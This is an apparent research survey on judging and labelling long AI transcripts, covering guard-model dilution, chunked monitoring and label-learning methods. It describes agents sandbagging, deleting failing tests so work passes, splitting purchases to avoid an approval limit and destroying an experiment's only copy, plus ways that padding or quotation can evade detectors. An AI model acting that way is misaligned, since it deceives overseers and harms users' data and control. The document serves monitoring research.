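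In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested the effects of dilution and length separately on 15 guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. They surrounded short prompts and responses with harmless Wikipedia passages, up to a total of about 32,000 words. Average recall on the harmful texts fell from 76% at the shortest length to 25% at the longest. When they reached the same lengths by repeating the harmful text instead, recall fell only from 85% to 67.5%. On these figures, dilution accounts for about two thirds of the first drop and length for the rest.

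Accuracy on harmless texts hardly changed on average as the text grew, so these models' judgments behaved more like a mean over the text than a maximum. In the six models that Chen, Wu and Hu examined internally, the share of attention on the harmful passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its original value. When they kept only the harmful text, recall on these models rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. Keeping an equal amount of random filler instead lowered recall to 24%, so shortening the text was not enough.

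To counter dilution, they cut texts into chunks of 64 to 512 words and flagged a text if the model classified any chunk as unsafe. They chose the chunk size separately for each model and text length, and could choose not to cut at all. The average F1, a score that combines precision and recall, rose from 64.9 to 82.0. On two sets of responses that they had padded in the same way, it rose from 51.8 to 78.5 and from 53.6 to 76.0. Almost all of the gain came from models that had performed poorly on long texts. PolyGuard, which was already fairly robust to length, did not improve.

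Recall also fell by 33 to 41 points when the filler was conversation, code or Chinese text, so the effect doesn't depend on using English encyclopedia articles as filler. But all of these tests used artificially padded text. In a real transcript, the steps around a fault concern the same task and may help a judge understand the fault.

### Judging the quality of long outputs

A judge of harmful content looks for something in the text, but a judge of a research report's quality must also notice what is missing and how the sections fit together. LongJudgeBench, Chen and colleagues' benchmark of long outputs, tests this broader ability with 1,944 judging tasks from six data sets: two of research reports and one each of scientific surveys, creative writing, long reasoning and medical reviews.

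Human experts supplied the reference verdicts. In five of the data sets, Chen and colleagues measured how often a judge's preference between two outputs matched the experts' preference, whether the judge compared, scored or ranked them. For the reasoning data, they measured how often the judge correctly classified the final answer as right or wrong. They tested eight judges, counting one model twice because they ran it with and without extended reasoning. They tested each judge in up to four settings: with no help, with a rubric, with reference material such as a model answer, and with both.

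The best combination, Qwen3-Max with reference material, was 67.4% accurate. The 32 combinations averaged 56.4%, and only 12 exceeded 60%. Chen and colleagues compare these figures with 50% for random choices between two outputs. The comparison is rough because a judge also had to recognise ties to get full marks, and refusals and overlong inputs counted as errors.

Reference material raised judges' average accuracy from 53.3% to 58.7%. Most of this gain came from the reasoning data, where a judge can compare the final answer with the correct one and accuracy rose from 54.9% to 81.7%. A rubric helped more with research reports but made judges worse on some other tasks.

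Chen and colleagues also divided each data set into four equal groups by output length and tested four of the stronger judges without help. Accuracy generally fell with length on the surveys, the reasoning data and one of the two sets of research reports. On the other set, it peaked in the second-shortest group. Some judges did better on longer creative writing, and the medical reviews showed no clear pattern. These results don't contradict *LongGuard*, which kept the harmful passage the same and changed only its surroundings. In LongJudgeBench, longer and shorter outputs differ in content and often answer different questions, so some may be easier or harder to judge for reasons unrelated to length.

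Length can mislead a judge in a way that no pooling formula captures. In one case, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The answer ran to about 12,000 tokens, mostly on software commands and general background, with only a few sentences on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. A judge that looks for a bad passage will not find one, because the fault is an omission.

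A judge's choice between two long outputs can also depend on the order in which it reads them. When Chen and colleagues swapped the order of two pieces of creative writing, GPT-4o-mini chose the same position both times, and therefore a different piece, in 78.7% of pairs. Kimi-K2.6 did so in 10.6%. They averaged accuracy over both orders, which prevents a judge from gaining by always favouring one position but doesn't make its verdicts reliable.

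Finding the faulty step also gets harder with length. *DeFA* (2026) tests a method for this on the Who&When logs. The method identified the exact step in 45.8% of logs with 11 to 32 steps, but in only 17.2% of those with 33 to 130. Some decline is unavoidable because a longer log has more steps to choose from. Random guessing would be right 3% to 9% of the time in the shorter group and 1% to 3% in the longer one.

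### Reading a transcript in chunks

A small experiment in 2026 tested whether a judge catches more when it reads a transcript in chunks. It used 553 agent transcripts of up to 150,000 tokens from MALT, a METR data set. Of these, 293 were harmless and 260 showed sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. METR had instructed the agent to sandbag in most of the sandbagging transcripts, and the experimenters removed the instruction before the judge read them.

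The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, read each transcript as a whole and scored it from 0 to 100. It then scored the same transcript in chunks of 20 messages, and the highest chunk score became the transcript's score. The threshold was 50 in both cases.

Among the transcripts that whole reading missed, chunked reading caught about 93% of those in which the agent only partly solved a problem, about 86% of those in which it pretended to be a weaker model, and about 45% of the refusals. For sabotage, the gain was marginal. Whole reading caught only one transcript that chunked reading missed.

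Chunked reading raised no false alarms on the 293 harmless transcripts, even though using the highest chunk score gives each transcript more chances to raise one. The judge's scores were mostly close to 0 or 100, and the highest of many scores near 0 is still near 0. But 293 transcripts without a false alarm can't rule out a true false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, a developer who monitors 100,000 harmless runs would have to review about 1,000 false alarms.

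A short context window does not explain what GPT-4.1 mini missed when it read whole transcripts. It can read a million tokens at once, and in OpenAI's own tests it retrieved a planted fact from every position in a text of that length. But finding a requested fact is easier than deciding whether an agent's conduct adds up to sandbagging. The experimenters suspect that in the categories where chunking helped a lot, the evidence was concentrated in a few messages and the rest of the transcript diluted it, but they did not measure this. They also tested only one small judge and one chunk size, so a stronger model might gain much less from chunking.

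Splitting a transcript into chunks can also remove context that the judge needs. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) evaluates agents that operate a computer, in runs of up to hundreds of steps. Its judge must decide which subgoal each step serves and whether the step makes progress towards it. A click on "Save" may complete a subgoal or do nothing, depending on what the agent did before. After extensive trials of different designs, the researchers had the judge evaluate the entire run in one request.

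Neither way of reading the transcripts caught anything in two MALT categories, which together make up 27% of the sandbagging transcripts. In the first category, with 53 transcripts, METR had told the agent to reason about aspects of the task that it didn't need for a normal solution. In the second, with 17 transcripts, the agent gave up although it could have continued. The judge scored all of these transcripts close to 0, and taking the maximum chunk score didn't help because every chunk scored close to 0.

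When agents sandbagged by giving up, the chunks may have contained too little context to show it. Twenty messages of an agent abandoning a task can look like an honest failure unless the reader knows what else the agent could have tried. That can't be the full explanation, because the judge missed the same transcripts when it had every message. It may not have treated giving up as sandbagging. If so, the developer would have to change the judge's instructions or training rather than the size of the chunks.

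## When a positive part does not make the whole positive

Suppose a reviewer reads only steps 131 to 140 of the invoice transcript, sees the agent delete the failing test at step 140, and labels that step positive. Under the standard assumption, the transcript is then positive too, and she doesn't have to read the other 190 steps. This inference can be wrong even if her label is right, because it needs three premises:

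1. The part means the same in the whole as it does on its own.
2. Nothing elsewhere in the whole cancels it.
3. The criterion for the whole asks whether a fault occurs, regardless of how many there are or what comes of them.

For some criteria, all three premises are safe to assume. If the criterion is whether the agent ever ran a command that deletes a file, one such command makes the whole transcript positive, whatever the other steps contain. But the second and third premises are both doubtful if the criterion is whether the agent left the program worse than it found it.

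### A harmful sentence in quotation marks

Suppose a student asks a model about wartime propaganda. The answer quotes a poster that calls an ethnic group vermin, then explains why the claim was false and what it led to. Someone who sees only the quoted sentence would label it hateful, but the whole answer is a reasonable history lesson.

Philosophers of language would say that the answer mentions the sentence without using it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) examines this distinction in replies that object to hateful posts. Such replies often repeat the words they object to, and detectors then classify the replies as hateful too. Earlier work had found similar false positives in toxic-comment detectors, for example on a comment whose author reports deleting an insult.

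A simple remedy is to remove quotations before scoring. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) tested whether mentions explained the high toxicity scores of such replies by deleting all block quotes, replacing common slurs with the word "person" and recalculating the scores. Removing quotations only works if the formatting marks them, and a detector that always removed them would let users easily hide harmful text by formatting it as a quotation.

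Quoting harmful content also doesn't always make it harmless. A quoted insult may no longer insult anyone, but working instructions for a weapon are just as dangerous inside quotation marks, so the first premise still holds for such content.

Reasoning traces contain something similar to quotation. A proof by contradiction starts by assuming something the writer knows or suspects is false, such as "suppose that √2 is a fraction". That sentence would be an error on its own, but it is a correct first step in the proof, so a labeller who marks it wrong has misread it.

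### Sensitive words in harmless text

Probes can make the same mistake as a labeller who sees one sentence. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise high-stakes conversations, in which a wrong answer could do real harm. To stop the probes from relying on signal words such as "emergency", they trained a simple classifier that uses only which words occur, then removed the training examples it classified most confidently. The probes still flagged "I took my food delivery via the emergency exit" as high-stakes.

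For these probes, taking the maximum over tokens or windows worked less well than averaging or attention. McKenzie and colleagues think a few high-scoring tokens carry too little context to show what is at stake. Windows worked well for the Gemini probes, but those were meant to detect a compact harmful request, which a reader can often recognise without the surrounding text.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* addresses false alarms triggered by keywords in conversations about biological and chemical weapons, where researchers and novelists use many of the same terms as people with bad intentions. Each training label covers a whole exchange between a user and an assistant. The probe scores every token and averages the scores over each window of 16 consecutive tokens. The exchange's score is the mean of its eight highest window averages, so a single high window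 is not enough to give the exchange a high score.

During training, the researchers also penalise isolated spikes. Let z̄ₜ be the average score of the window that ends at token t. Each window gets a weight pₜ between 0 and 1, which is larger when z̄ₜ is higher, and the penalty is the weighted variance

Σ pₜ(z̄ₜ − μ)² / Σ pₜ

where μ is the weighted mean of the window averages. Suppose 99 windows of an exchange score −2 and one scores 4. The penalty is then about 1.1, whereas it would be 0 if all 100 windows scored −2. The researchers apply it only to harmless exchanges, because the evidence in a harmful one can be patchy for good reason, for example if a request comes at the start and the follow-up questions much later.

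The study reports a 35.55% gain in recall at a false-positive rate of 1% over strong baselines that also score text as it appears. This figure is probably in percentage points, because the 16.80% gain reported beside it is 82.15 minus 65.35, for probes on Llama 3.1 8B in the biology tests. The 16.80% gain is in a variant of AUROC that covers only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10% and gives extra weight to the lowest. Ordinary AUROC rose only from 97.40% to 98.21% in the same tests, so it would have shown little of the improvement.

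Averaging the highest windows accounted for most of the 16.80-point gain, raising the score to 78.83 on its own, and the penalty added the rest. In the chemistry tests, the score was 80.96 without a penalty, 81.68 with a penalty on harmless exchanges only, and 80.95 with a penalty on all exchanges, so extending the penalty to harmful exchanges cancelled its benefit. These differences are smaller than the variation between training runs, but the three settings ranked in the same order for the two other models.

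The eight windows are weaker evidence than eight separate passages would be. A new window starts at every token, so eight consecutive windows cover only 23 tokens and share nine of them. An extreme score on one shared token could raise all eight averages. The method therefore requires a short stretch of text to score high on average, which is stricter than requiring a single high-scoring token but doesn't ensure that different parts of the conversation support the same conclusion.

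On general high-stakes conversations from McKenzie and colleagues, the method scored only 0.3 to 1.1 points above the baseline it builds on and up to 1.4 points below the best competing probe. These conversations averaged about 300 tokens, compared with about 3,000 in the weapons data. The researchers suspect two causes, short texts that give the probe too little sustained evidence and loosely defined labels, but their tests don't separate them.

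They also tested the probes on 448 harmless prompts that each contained a term linked to biological weapons, in settings such as crossword clues, translations and spelling corrections. Every probe and a fine-tuned language model did worse on these prompts than on the main biology tests. The new method came second on both models they emphasise. In one example, a novelist asks for a name for an invented disease and suggests "Neo-Ebola". The older probe wrongly flagged this prompt, but the new one did not. Most probes still failed on questions about how to win a computer game about spreading a plague.

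Long professional conversations also remained difficult. If a microbiologist uses alarming terms in every paragraph, many windows score high for the same innocent reason, so requiring several high scores doesn't help. High scores on several parts are good evidence only if the parts would not all be misleading in the same way.

### Errors that a later step corrects

The second premise, that nothing cancels the positive part, often fails in reasoning traces because models try ideas, notice mistakes and start again. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,260 traces from five models. Language models divided each trace into steps and linked every step to the earlier ones it relied on. For the maths and science questions, a judge model also labelled the reasoning steps as right or wrong.

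In the three models trained for long reasoning, 79.6% of the wrong steps did not lead to any answer, usually because the model abandoned that line of thought. 14.4% led to a wrong final answer and 6.0% to a correct one. A wrong step is therefore poor evidence that the answer is wrong. However, these percentages apply to steps rather than traces, and in a trace with twenty wrong steps, just one of them can make the answer wrong.

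The share of unused errors may also be too high. If the annotating model misses a link between a wrong step and the answer, it counts an error that affected the answer as unused. The model's links matched those of human annotators with an F1 of 0.65, although the score was 0.87 on 30 traces that the researchers corrected by hand.

These models checked their work in the middle of a trace about 19 times on average, three times as often as they checked a finished answer. When they explicitly replaced an earlier statement, the judge rated 64% of the original statements and 84% of the replacements as correct. So a phrase like "wait, that's not right" doesn't prove that the earlier statement was wrong or that its replacement is right.

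*When the Chain Breaks* (2026), a study of a tool for inspecting such traces, describes a participant who examined a 97-step trace in which the tool had marked many errors. She noticed that some of the errors had no effect on distant steps. A few hesitant steps followed each of these errors, and she found that the model had corrected itself several times.

Agents seem to recover from mistakes less often. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, analysed 2,518 runs of agents that repaired software, operated computers or analysed biological data. After its first mistake, an agent still solved the task in 30.5% of runs and never noticed the mistake in 38.5%. A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be incorrect after an incorrect step as after a correct one. One likely reason is that an agent's mistakes change files and settings,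 whereas a model can drop a line of reasoning without having to undo anything. The comparison with Lee and colleagues is loose because they counted wrong steps rather than runs.

The 30.5% figure means that a developer who treated every run with a mistake as a failure would be wrong about almost a third of those runs. A reviewer often can't tell from an excerpt which runs these are. Zhao and colleagues distinguish transient errors, which the agent later repairs, from the decisive error that determines the failure, and they identify the decisive error only after reading the whole run. Half of their failed runs had reached the decisive error by step 7, half were past recovery by around step 12, and half had shown the first visible sign of trouble by around step 16. A reviewer who labels only steps 1 to 10 may see the error without learning whether the agent recovered from it.

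### The deleted test comes back

Suppose that in the invoice run, the agent restores the deleted test at step 150, repairs the program properly and passes the complete test suite at step 160. The transcript is negative if the criterion is whether the finished program is missing any tests, but if the criterion is whether the agent tampered with the tests at any point, it is positive regardless of what the agent does later. A developer about to release the program may want the first label, while one deciding how closely to supervise the agent needs the second.

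The choice also affects training. Under the first criterion, the transcript is labeled negative even though it contains a deletion. A learner that relies on the standard assumption would therefore treat all 200 steps as good, and might then accept other deletions, including ones that are never reversed. Leaving such transcripts out of the negative examples would avoid this, but someone has to find them first. The annotation guidelines for *CodeTracer* provide a way to do so. In successful runs, annotators mark steps whose effects the agent later reverses or replaces.

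Some actions can't be undone. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The agent finished the project, and the benchmark counted the run as solved. Rahman and colleagues also define recovery only by whether the agent solves the task, so a run like this could count as a recovery even though the data are gone. They examined safety separately for this reason.

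### One slip in a good essay

The third premise can fail even when the others hold. Suppose a 2,000-word essay on the French Revolution gives one wrong date. The date is wrong both alone and in context, and no later sentence corrects it. The essay is positive for the criterion "contains a factual error" but negative for "needs rewriting". For the second criterion, a rule that counts or weighs faults would fit better than the standard assumption.

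Asking only whether an output contains a fault also favours short outputs. If each factual claim has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an essay with 20 claims has an 18% chance of containing an error and one with 100 claims has a 63% chance, even though both are equally accurate per claim. A system that loses its whole reward for a single error could earn more reward just by making fewer claims.

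The amount of error is no better as a general criterion, because one wrong digit in a drug dose can make an otherwise excellent medical answer dangerous. If the verdict on the whole depends on how serious the faults are, labellers need to record the severity of each one.

### Faults without a faulty part

If the three premises hold, one positive part makes the whole positive, which is the inequality

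Y ≥ max(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ)

The standard assumption also needs the converse, Y ≤ max(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ), which means a whole with no positive part is negative. This requires every fault to lie within a single part, but several common kinds do not.

An omission can't be found in any one part of an output. Suppose an answer about chest pain describes the possible causes accurately but never advises the reader to call an ambulance. Every sentence is correct, so every part is labeled negative for errors. Someone has to read the whole answer to know that the advice is missing, though a single excerpt can be enough to show that it is present.

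A contradiction involves two parts, as with the conflicting revenue figures on pages 3 and 37. Treating pairs of pages as parts can capture such contradictions in principle, but random excerpts will rarely contain both pages. A reviewer who reads three of twenty blocks at random has only a 1.6% chance of seeing two particular blocks, compared with 15% for a single one.

An agent can also leave a task unfinished without taking a faulty step. Suppose it has to correct the date format in five files, fixes three of them correctly and stops. Rahman and colleagues use the term "diffuse failures" for runs that fail without a single decisive mistake. They count a decision as an error only if it changes something, so an agent could read files until it ran out of steps and fail without making an error.

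A different labelling rule would locate some of these failures in particular steps. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), annotators accept an agent's search query the first time. If the agent repeats it after getting the same useless result, they mark every repetition as contributing to the failure. An annotator who saw each query alone could not apply this rule, because the repeated queries can be identical to the first.

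Finally, harm can build up over many steps that are individually permitted. Suppose an agent may spend up to $500 per purchase without approval, and it makes ten purchases of $400 from the same supplier. Each purchase is within the limit, but together they avoid the approval that a single $4,000 order would have required. A detector that scores each purchase separately would find no violation.

### Giving the labeller more context

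When a part is misleading on its own, the most direct remedy is to show the labeller what surrounds it. Zhao and colleagues distinguish failures that are visible in the agent's behaviour from those that a reader can recognise only by comparing the behaviour with the task's requirements. For example, if the user asked for the newest invoices first, a step that sorts them oldest first is wrong, but it looks fine to anyone who hasn't read the request. Attaching the original instructions to every excerpt would be an easy way to let labellers catch such failures.

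Labellers also need a rule for steps that follow an error. Suppose a reasoning trace needs the value of 7 × 8 + 6 and contains the four steps in the table. Researchers have handled such cases differently. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) counts a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier error, and as right again once it corrects the error or starts a sound new approach. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) discards everything after the first wrong step, because the correctness of later steps is ambiguous. In *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?* (2026), annotators mark errors that the trace later fixes, and the researchers exclude these errors from their analysis.

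| Step | Judge each step alone | Carry errors forward | Cut after the first error | Leave out corrected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 8 = 54 | wrong | wrong | wrong | left out |
| 54 + 6 = 60 | right | wrong | discarded | right |
| No, 7 × 8 = 56 | right | right | discarded | right |
| 56 + 6 = 62 | right | right | discarded | right |

The final answer, 62, is correct. Under the standard assumption, only the last rule's part labels imply that the trace is correct. That rule would be bad for measuring how often a model makes arithmetic mistakes, because it omits the ones the model catches. Carrying errors forward keeps the most information about recovery, but the labeller has to work out what every later step depends on.

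Larger parts can include the correction along with the error. If the invoice run is split into blocks of 20 steps, the deletion at step 140 falls at the end of one block and the restoration at step 150 falls in the next. If a new 20-step block starts every ten steps instead, the block from step 131 to step 150 contains both, but the reviewer reads almost every step twice.

Overlap alone doesn't solve the problem if the highest block score becomes the transcript's score. The block from step 121 to step 140 still contains the deletion but not the correction, so it gets a high score. Overlap does help with contradictions and other faults spread over nearby steps, since one block that shows the fault is enough. For corrections, the developer has to make sure that the block used to judge a deletion also includes what the agent did next.

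### Evidence of cancellation and a second reading

A more reliable approach for corrected errors is to label the cancellation explicitly. Let cᵢ = 1 if something later in the transcript cancels the fault in part i, and cᵢ = 0 otherwise. The verdict is then

Y = max(y₁(1 − c₁), y₂(1 − c₂), …, yₙ(1 − cₙ))

The transcript is positive if at least one fault remains uncancelled. If the harm is irreversible, or if the criterion is whether a fault ever occurred, every cᵢ is 0 and the formula reduces to the standard assumption.

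*ReTerm* (2026), a study that trains agents to recover from errors, sets a sensible standard for such labels. Under its annotation rules, an error counts as recovered only if the transcript shows the error, the corrective action and later evidence that the correction worked. The agent's own claim is not enough, and neither is overall success, which may have another cause. In the invoice run, a message at step 150 that the test is back would therefore not count as evidence, but the test's name in the passing suite's output at step 160 would. The reviewer should still check that the agent restored the original test and not a weaker one. Unlike yes-or-no labels, the rules let the annotator choose "uncertain" when the evidence is missing.

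The developer can also have a person or a language model reread the whole of any transcript that a detector flags. In the earlier example of 1,000 transcripts, the detector flagged 59, including 19 false alarms. Rereading 59 transcripts takes far less work than reading 1,000 and could remove all 19 false alarms. But it can't recover the ten deleted tests that the detector missed. It also doesn't help with omissions and other faults that don't appear in any single part, since the detector may never flag those transcripts.

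McKenzie and colleagues tested a version of this arrangement. Their probe scored every conversation, and a language model then scored the ones where the probe's scores were least certain. Averaging the two scores for these conversations gave better results than either method alone across a range of computing budgets. This can correct only mistakes in the uncertain range, so a confident false alarm caused by one striking word would not get a second score.

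A second reader can also miss things, as the experiments with long transcripts showed, so reading the whole does not guarantee a correct judgment. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez et al., 2026) compared the two ways of reading on 237 numbered solutions to hard physics questions. Eight language models looked for false steps, either in the complete solution or one step at a time without seeing the later steps. When the models read step by step, a single flagged step flagged the whole solution. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of sound solutions passed, was 0.637 for complete solutions and 0.614 for single steps.

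The models behind these averages differed widely. Reading step by step, the weakest model flagged about 82% of the sound solutions and the best about 3%. Yeadon and colleagues caution that the comparison changes several things at once, because the step-by-step readers judged each step separately and also lacked the later context. The solutions were also short, typically 10 to 13 steps when they contained an error, so the test provides little evidence about transcripts of several hundred steps.

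### Labelling a sample at both levels

A developer can test whether the standard assumption fits by taking a random sample of transcripts, having some people label the parts and others judge each whole, and counting how often the verdict on the whole differs from the one the part labels imply. Yeadon and colleagues' data already contain both kinds of label. Each part is a solution step, which is positive if it contains a false claim, and the whole is positive if the final answer is wrong.

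| | Final answer wrong | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| At least one false step | 83 | 24 |
| No false step | 0 | 130 |

Of the 107 solutions with a false step, 24 (22%) still reached the right answer. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 31%, and the true uncertainty is somewhat larger because the solutions come in groups of three to the same question. The zero in the bottom row means that every solution with a wrong answer had a false step. This is expected, because a wrong final answer is itself a false claim in the last step. In a similar table for agent runs, this cell would contain the diffuse failures.

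To find out why the verdicts disagree, Yeadon and colleagues sorted their 24 cases by the role of the error. In eight, the model corrected the error or made it while exploring an idea, so the second premise failed. Seven errors were in side remarks and seven were miscalculations that did not affect the requested result, so the third premise failed in these 14 cases. In the last two, the argument was unsound and the model reached the right result by luck.

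How often the standard assumption fails depends on the criterion for calling a whole solution positive. If any false claim makes a solution positive, the assumption is never wrong. If a solution counts as negative when it repairs its errors or makes them only while exploring, the assumption is wrong for 8 of the 107 solutions, or about 7%. The developer should therefore write down the criterion for the whole before anyone starts to label.

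Labeling errors can make step and transcript labels disagree even when the standard assumption holds exactly. If annotators mistakenly mark one in 1,000 harmless steps as positive, and their errors are independent, about 18% of clean 200-step transcripts will contain at least one such error, or about nine in 50. Someone has to reread the disputed cases before drawing conclusions from them. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed in 93% of cases on whether the final answer was right, in 86% on whether the solution contained an error and in only 43% on the exact step.

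The two sets of labels also have to be independent. In another experiment, Yeadon and colleagues told seven models that a solution's wrong final answer was known to be correct. The share of faulty solutions that the models flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they saw the true answer. In 177 cases, a model had found the exact false step before it was given any answer, and in 98 of these it now passed the solution. The experiment did not include human readers, but it would be prudent to hide the verdict on the whole from anyone who labels the parts.

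The sample has to include successful runs as well as failures. Annotators for *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* judged every checklist item for each run, but they marked the step at which a failure first became visible only in runs that failed. These step labels help explain failures but can't show how often a run succeeds despite a faulty step.

Even a sample of 50 transcripts would take one person about five weeks to label step by step, at roughly four hours per 200-step transcript. People labelling the parts can save time by stopping at the first positive step, which is enough to fill in the table, and reading on only if the verdict on the whole is negative. A sample this small can reveal frequent exceptions but can't rule out occasional ones. If 30 transcripts contain a positive part and all 30 are positive as wholes, the true exception rate could still be nearly 10%.

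## Learning from labelled excerpts and from imperfect labellers

When reviewers read only excerpts, most of a transcript's steps have no label. A developer can still train a detector or a reward model on these partial labels, but has to make assumptions about the unread steps and about how reliable the labels are.

### Comparing short clips

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train agents to do things that are easier to recognise than to define, such as making a simulated robot do backflips. They showed people two video clips of an agent, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. People took three to five seconds on average to answer, and gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did.

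These answers trained a reward model that scores every single step. For two clips A and B, the model's probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

where R_A is the sum of the step scores in clip A, and R_B is the same sum for clip B. If the sums are 2 and 1, the probability is 73%. Training adjusts the step scores until these probabilities fit people's answers as well as possible. Because people sometimes slip, Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that an answer is random.

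The formula assumes that a clip's value is the sum of the values of its steps, so the order of the steps makes no difference and no step changes the value of another. The agent then learns to maximise the sum of the step scores over complete runs, which extends the same assumption to those runs.

That is reasonable for a running robot, since each stride adds distance, but less so for the invoice transcript. If the deletion at step 140 scores −5 and each of the other 199 steps scores 0.1, the total is 14.9, while an honest run of 100 steps at 0.1 each totals only 10. A penalty for deleting tests deters the agent only if it outweighs what the agent gains by deleting them.

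Comparisons also leave the step scores partly undetermined. If all clips have the same length, adding 0.1 to every step's score raises both sums equally and changes none of the probabilities. This ambiguity did no harm in the robot and game experiments, because Christiano and colleagues had removed early endings from the tasks, so an agent couldn't gain by making its run longer or shorter. If transcripts differ in length, the extra 0.1 would favour longer ones, and comparisons of clips of equal length could not show whether that is right. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that comparisons determine which clip ranks higher but not the reward for each step. Its labellers also record a reason for each choice, and the model learns to predict the reason along with the reward.

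With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in eight simulated robot tasks. Results on Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level when people made the comparisons, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.

Longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent much of their time working out what was going on, so Christiano and colleagues looked for the shortest clips for which viewing time was proportional to clip length. A developer could choose the length of transcript excerpts in the same way.

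It also mattered when the clips were recorded. When all the comparisons came from the beginning of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Labels on excerpts from an early version of an agent may likewise give a reward model little information about what a later version does.

### An unmarked step is not a good step

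People comparing clips judge everything they see, but transcript reviewers often mark only the bad steps they notice. An unmarked step may be good, or it may be a bad step that the reviewer overlooked or never read. Copying a bad transcript's label to all its steps mislabels good steps as bad, whereas treating unmarked steps as good mislabels bad steps as good.

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed how to correct for this. Let y = 1 if a step is bad and s = 1 if a reviewer marked it. They assume that reviewers never mark a good step and that every bad step has the same chance c of being marked, whatever it looks like. For a step with features x,

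P(s = 1 | x) = P(y = 1 | x) · c

because a marked step has to be bad and also has to catch the reviewer's attention. Dividing by c gives

P(y = 1 | x) = P(s = 1 | x) / c

An ordinary classifier trained to distinguish marked from unmarked steps estimates P(s = 1 | x), the probability that a step is marked. Suppose reviewers mark 30% of bad steps, and the classifier's estimate for one step is 0.24. The probability that this step is bad is then 0.24/0.30 = 0.8. Of 100 steps like it, 80 are bad and reviewers mark 24 of those, which leaves 56 bad steps and 20 good ones unmarked.

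Dividing every score by the same number doesn't change their order, so a developer who only wants to rank steps can skip the correction. A developer who flags steps above a threshold needs it. A step is more likely bad than good once its marking probability exceeds 0.15, but applying the usual threshold of 0.5 to uncorrected scores would flag nothing, because a correct marking probability can't exceed 0.30.

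Elkan and Noto also use the result to train a better classifier. In the example, 56 of the 76 unmarked steps (74%) are bad, so each unmarked step enters the training data twice, once as a bad step with weight 0.74 and once as a good step with weight 0.26. Elkan and Noto tested this method on 2,453 proteins known to belong in a specialised database and 4,906 unlabelled ones, of which 348 also belonged there. It reached an F1 of 0.942, compared with 0.947 for a classifier that had all the correct labels. This was an easy test, because 88% of the positives had labels, compared with 30% in the example.

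The developer also has to know c. Elkan and Noto estimate it by averaging the classifier's scores over marked examples that were not used in training. This is correct if the features leave no doubt about whether a step is bad, since every marked step should then score exactly c. If the truly bad steps look only 80% likely to be bad on average, a developer whose true c is 0.30 will estimate it as 0.24, and every corrected probability will be too high by a quarter. A safer method, though it takes more work, is to have someone carefully reread a few complete transcripts and count how many of the bad steps the original reviewers marked.

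Missing labels distort evaluation as well as training. If reviewers mark 30% of bad steps, a perfect detector appears to have 30% precision, because the other 70% of its correct flags count as false alarms. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* shows that developers can correct measures such as precision if they know the share of positives among the unlabelled examples.

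### Reviewers who mark the obvious cases

People notice some faults more often than others. Suppose half of the bad steps delete a test and the other half weaken one, for example by accepting a wider range of answers. Suppose also that reviewers mark 55% of the deletions but only 5% of the weakened tests. They then mark 30% of bad steps overall, so a developer who assumes that every bad step is equally likely to be marked would divide every score by 0.30.

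| Step | True probability of being bad | Probability of being marked | Result of dividing by 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly an improper deletion | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.83 |
| Deletion that may be legitimate | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Clearly a weakened test | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Now even the ranking is wrong, because a clearly weakened test scores lower than a deletion that is probably legitimate. The developer could at least tell that something is wrong from the impossible probability of 1.83, but the error is much harder to notice if the developer estimates c from the marked steps. Eleven in twelve marked steps are deletions, so the estimate is about 0.51. The clear deletion then gets 1.08, which looks like a rounding error, and the weakened test gets 0.10.

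The correct procedure is to divide the scores for deletions by 0.55 and those for weakened tests by 0.05. Statisticians call these chances of getting a label propensity scores. According to *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, existing methods for biased labels either need estimates of these scores or make overly restrictive assumptions about how the labels arise. Estimating the 5% takes a careful second reading of many transcripts. Even with a good estimate, each marked weakening represents twenty real ones, so chance differences in a few marks can change the result considerably.

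### Excerpts chosen by a detector

Random excerpts seldom contain a rare fault, so a developer may let an existing detector choose what reviewers read. The labels then miss whatever the detector misses. Suppose the detector catches commands that delete test files but misses tests that the agent empties in a text editor. Reviewers never see an emptied test, so their chance of marking one is zero, and weighting the labels by dividing by that chance cannot correct for the omission. If the developer counts unread steps as good, the new detector learns to treat emptying a test as harmless. Testing the new detector on excerpts chosen by the old one would not reveal the error.

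Recording what reviewers read prevents part of this problem, because unread steps then have no label instead of a false one. To find the emptied tests, reviewers also need to read some excerpts to which the detector gives low scores. If they read all the high-scoring excerpts and a random 1% of the others, each randomly chosen excerpt represents 100 excerpts and can be given a weight of 100 in training. Reviewers may then find emptied tests, but a single lucky find or labelling mistake in the random sample has a large influence on training.

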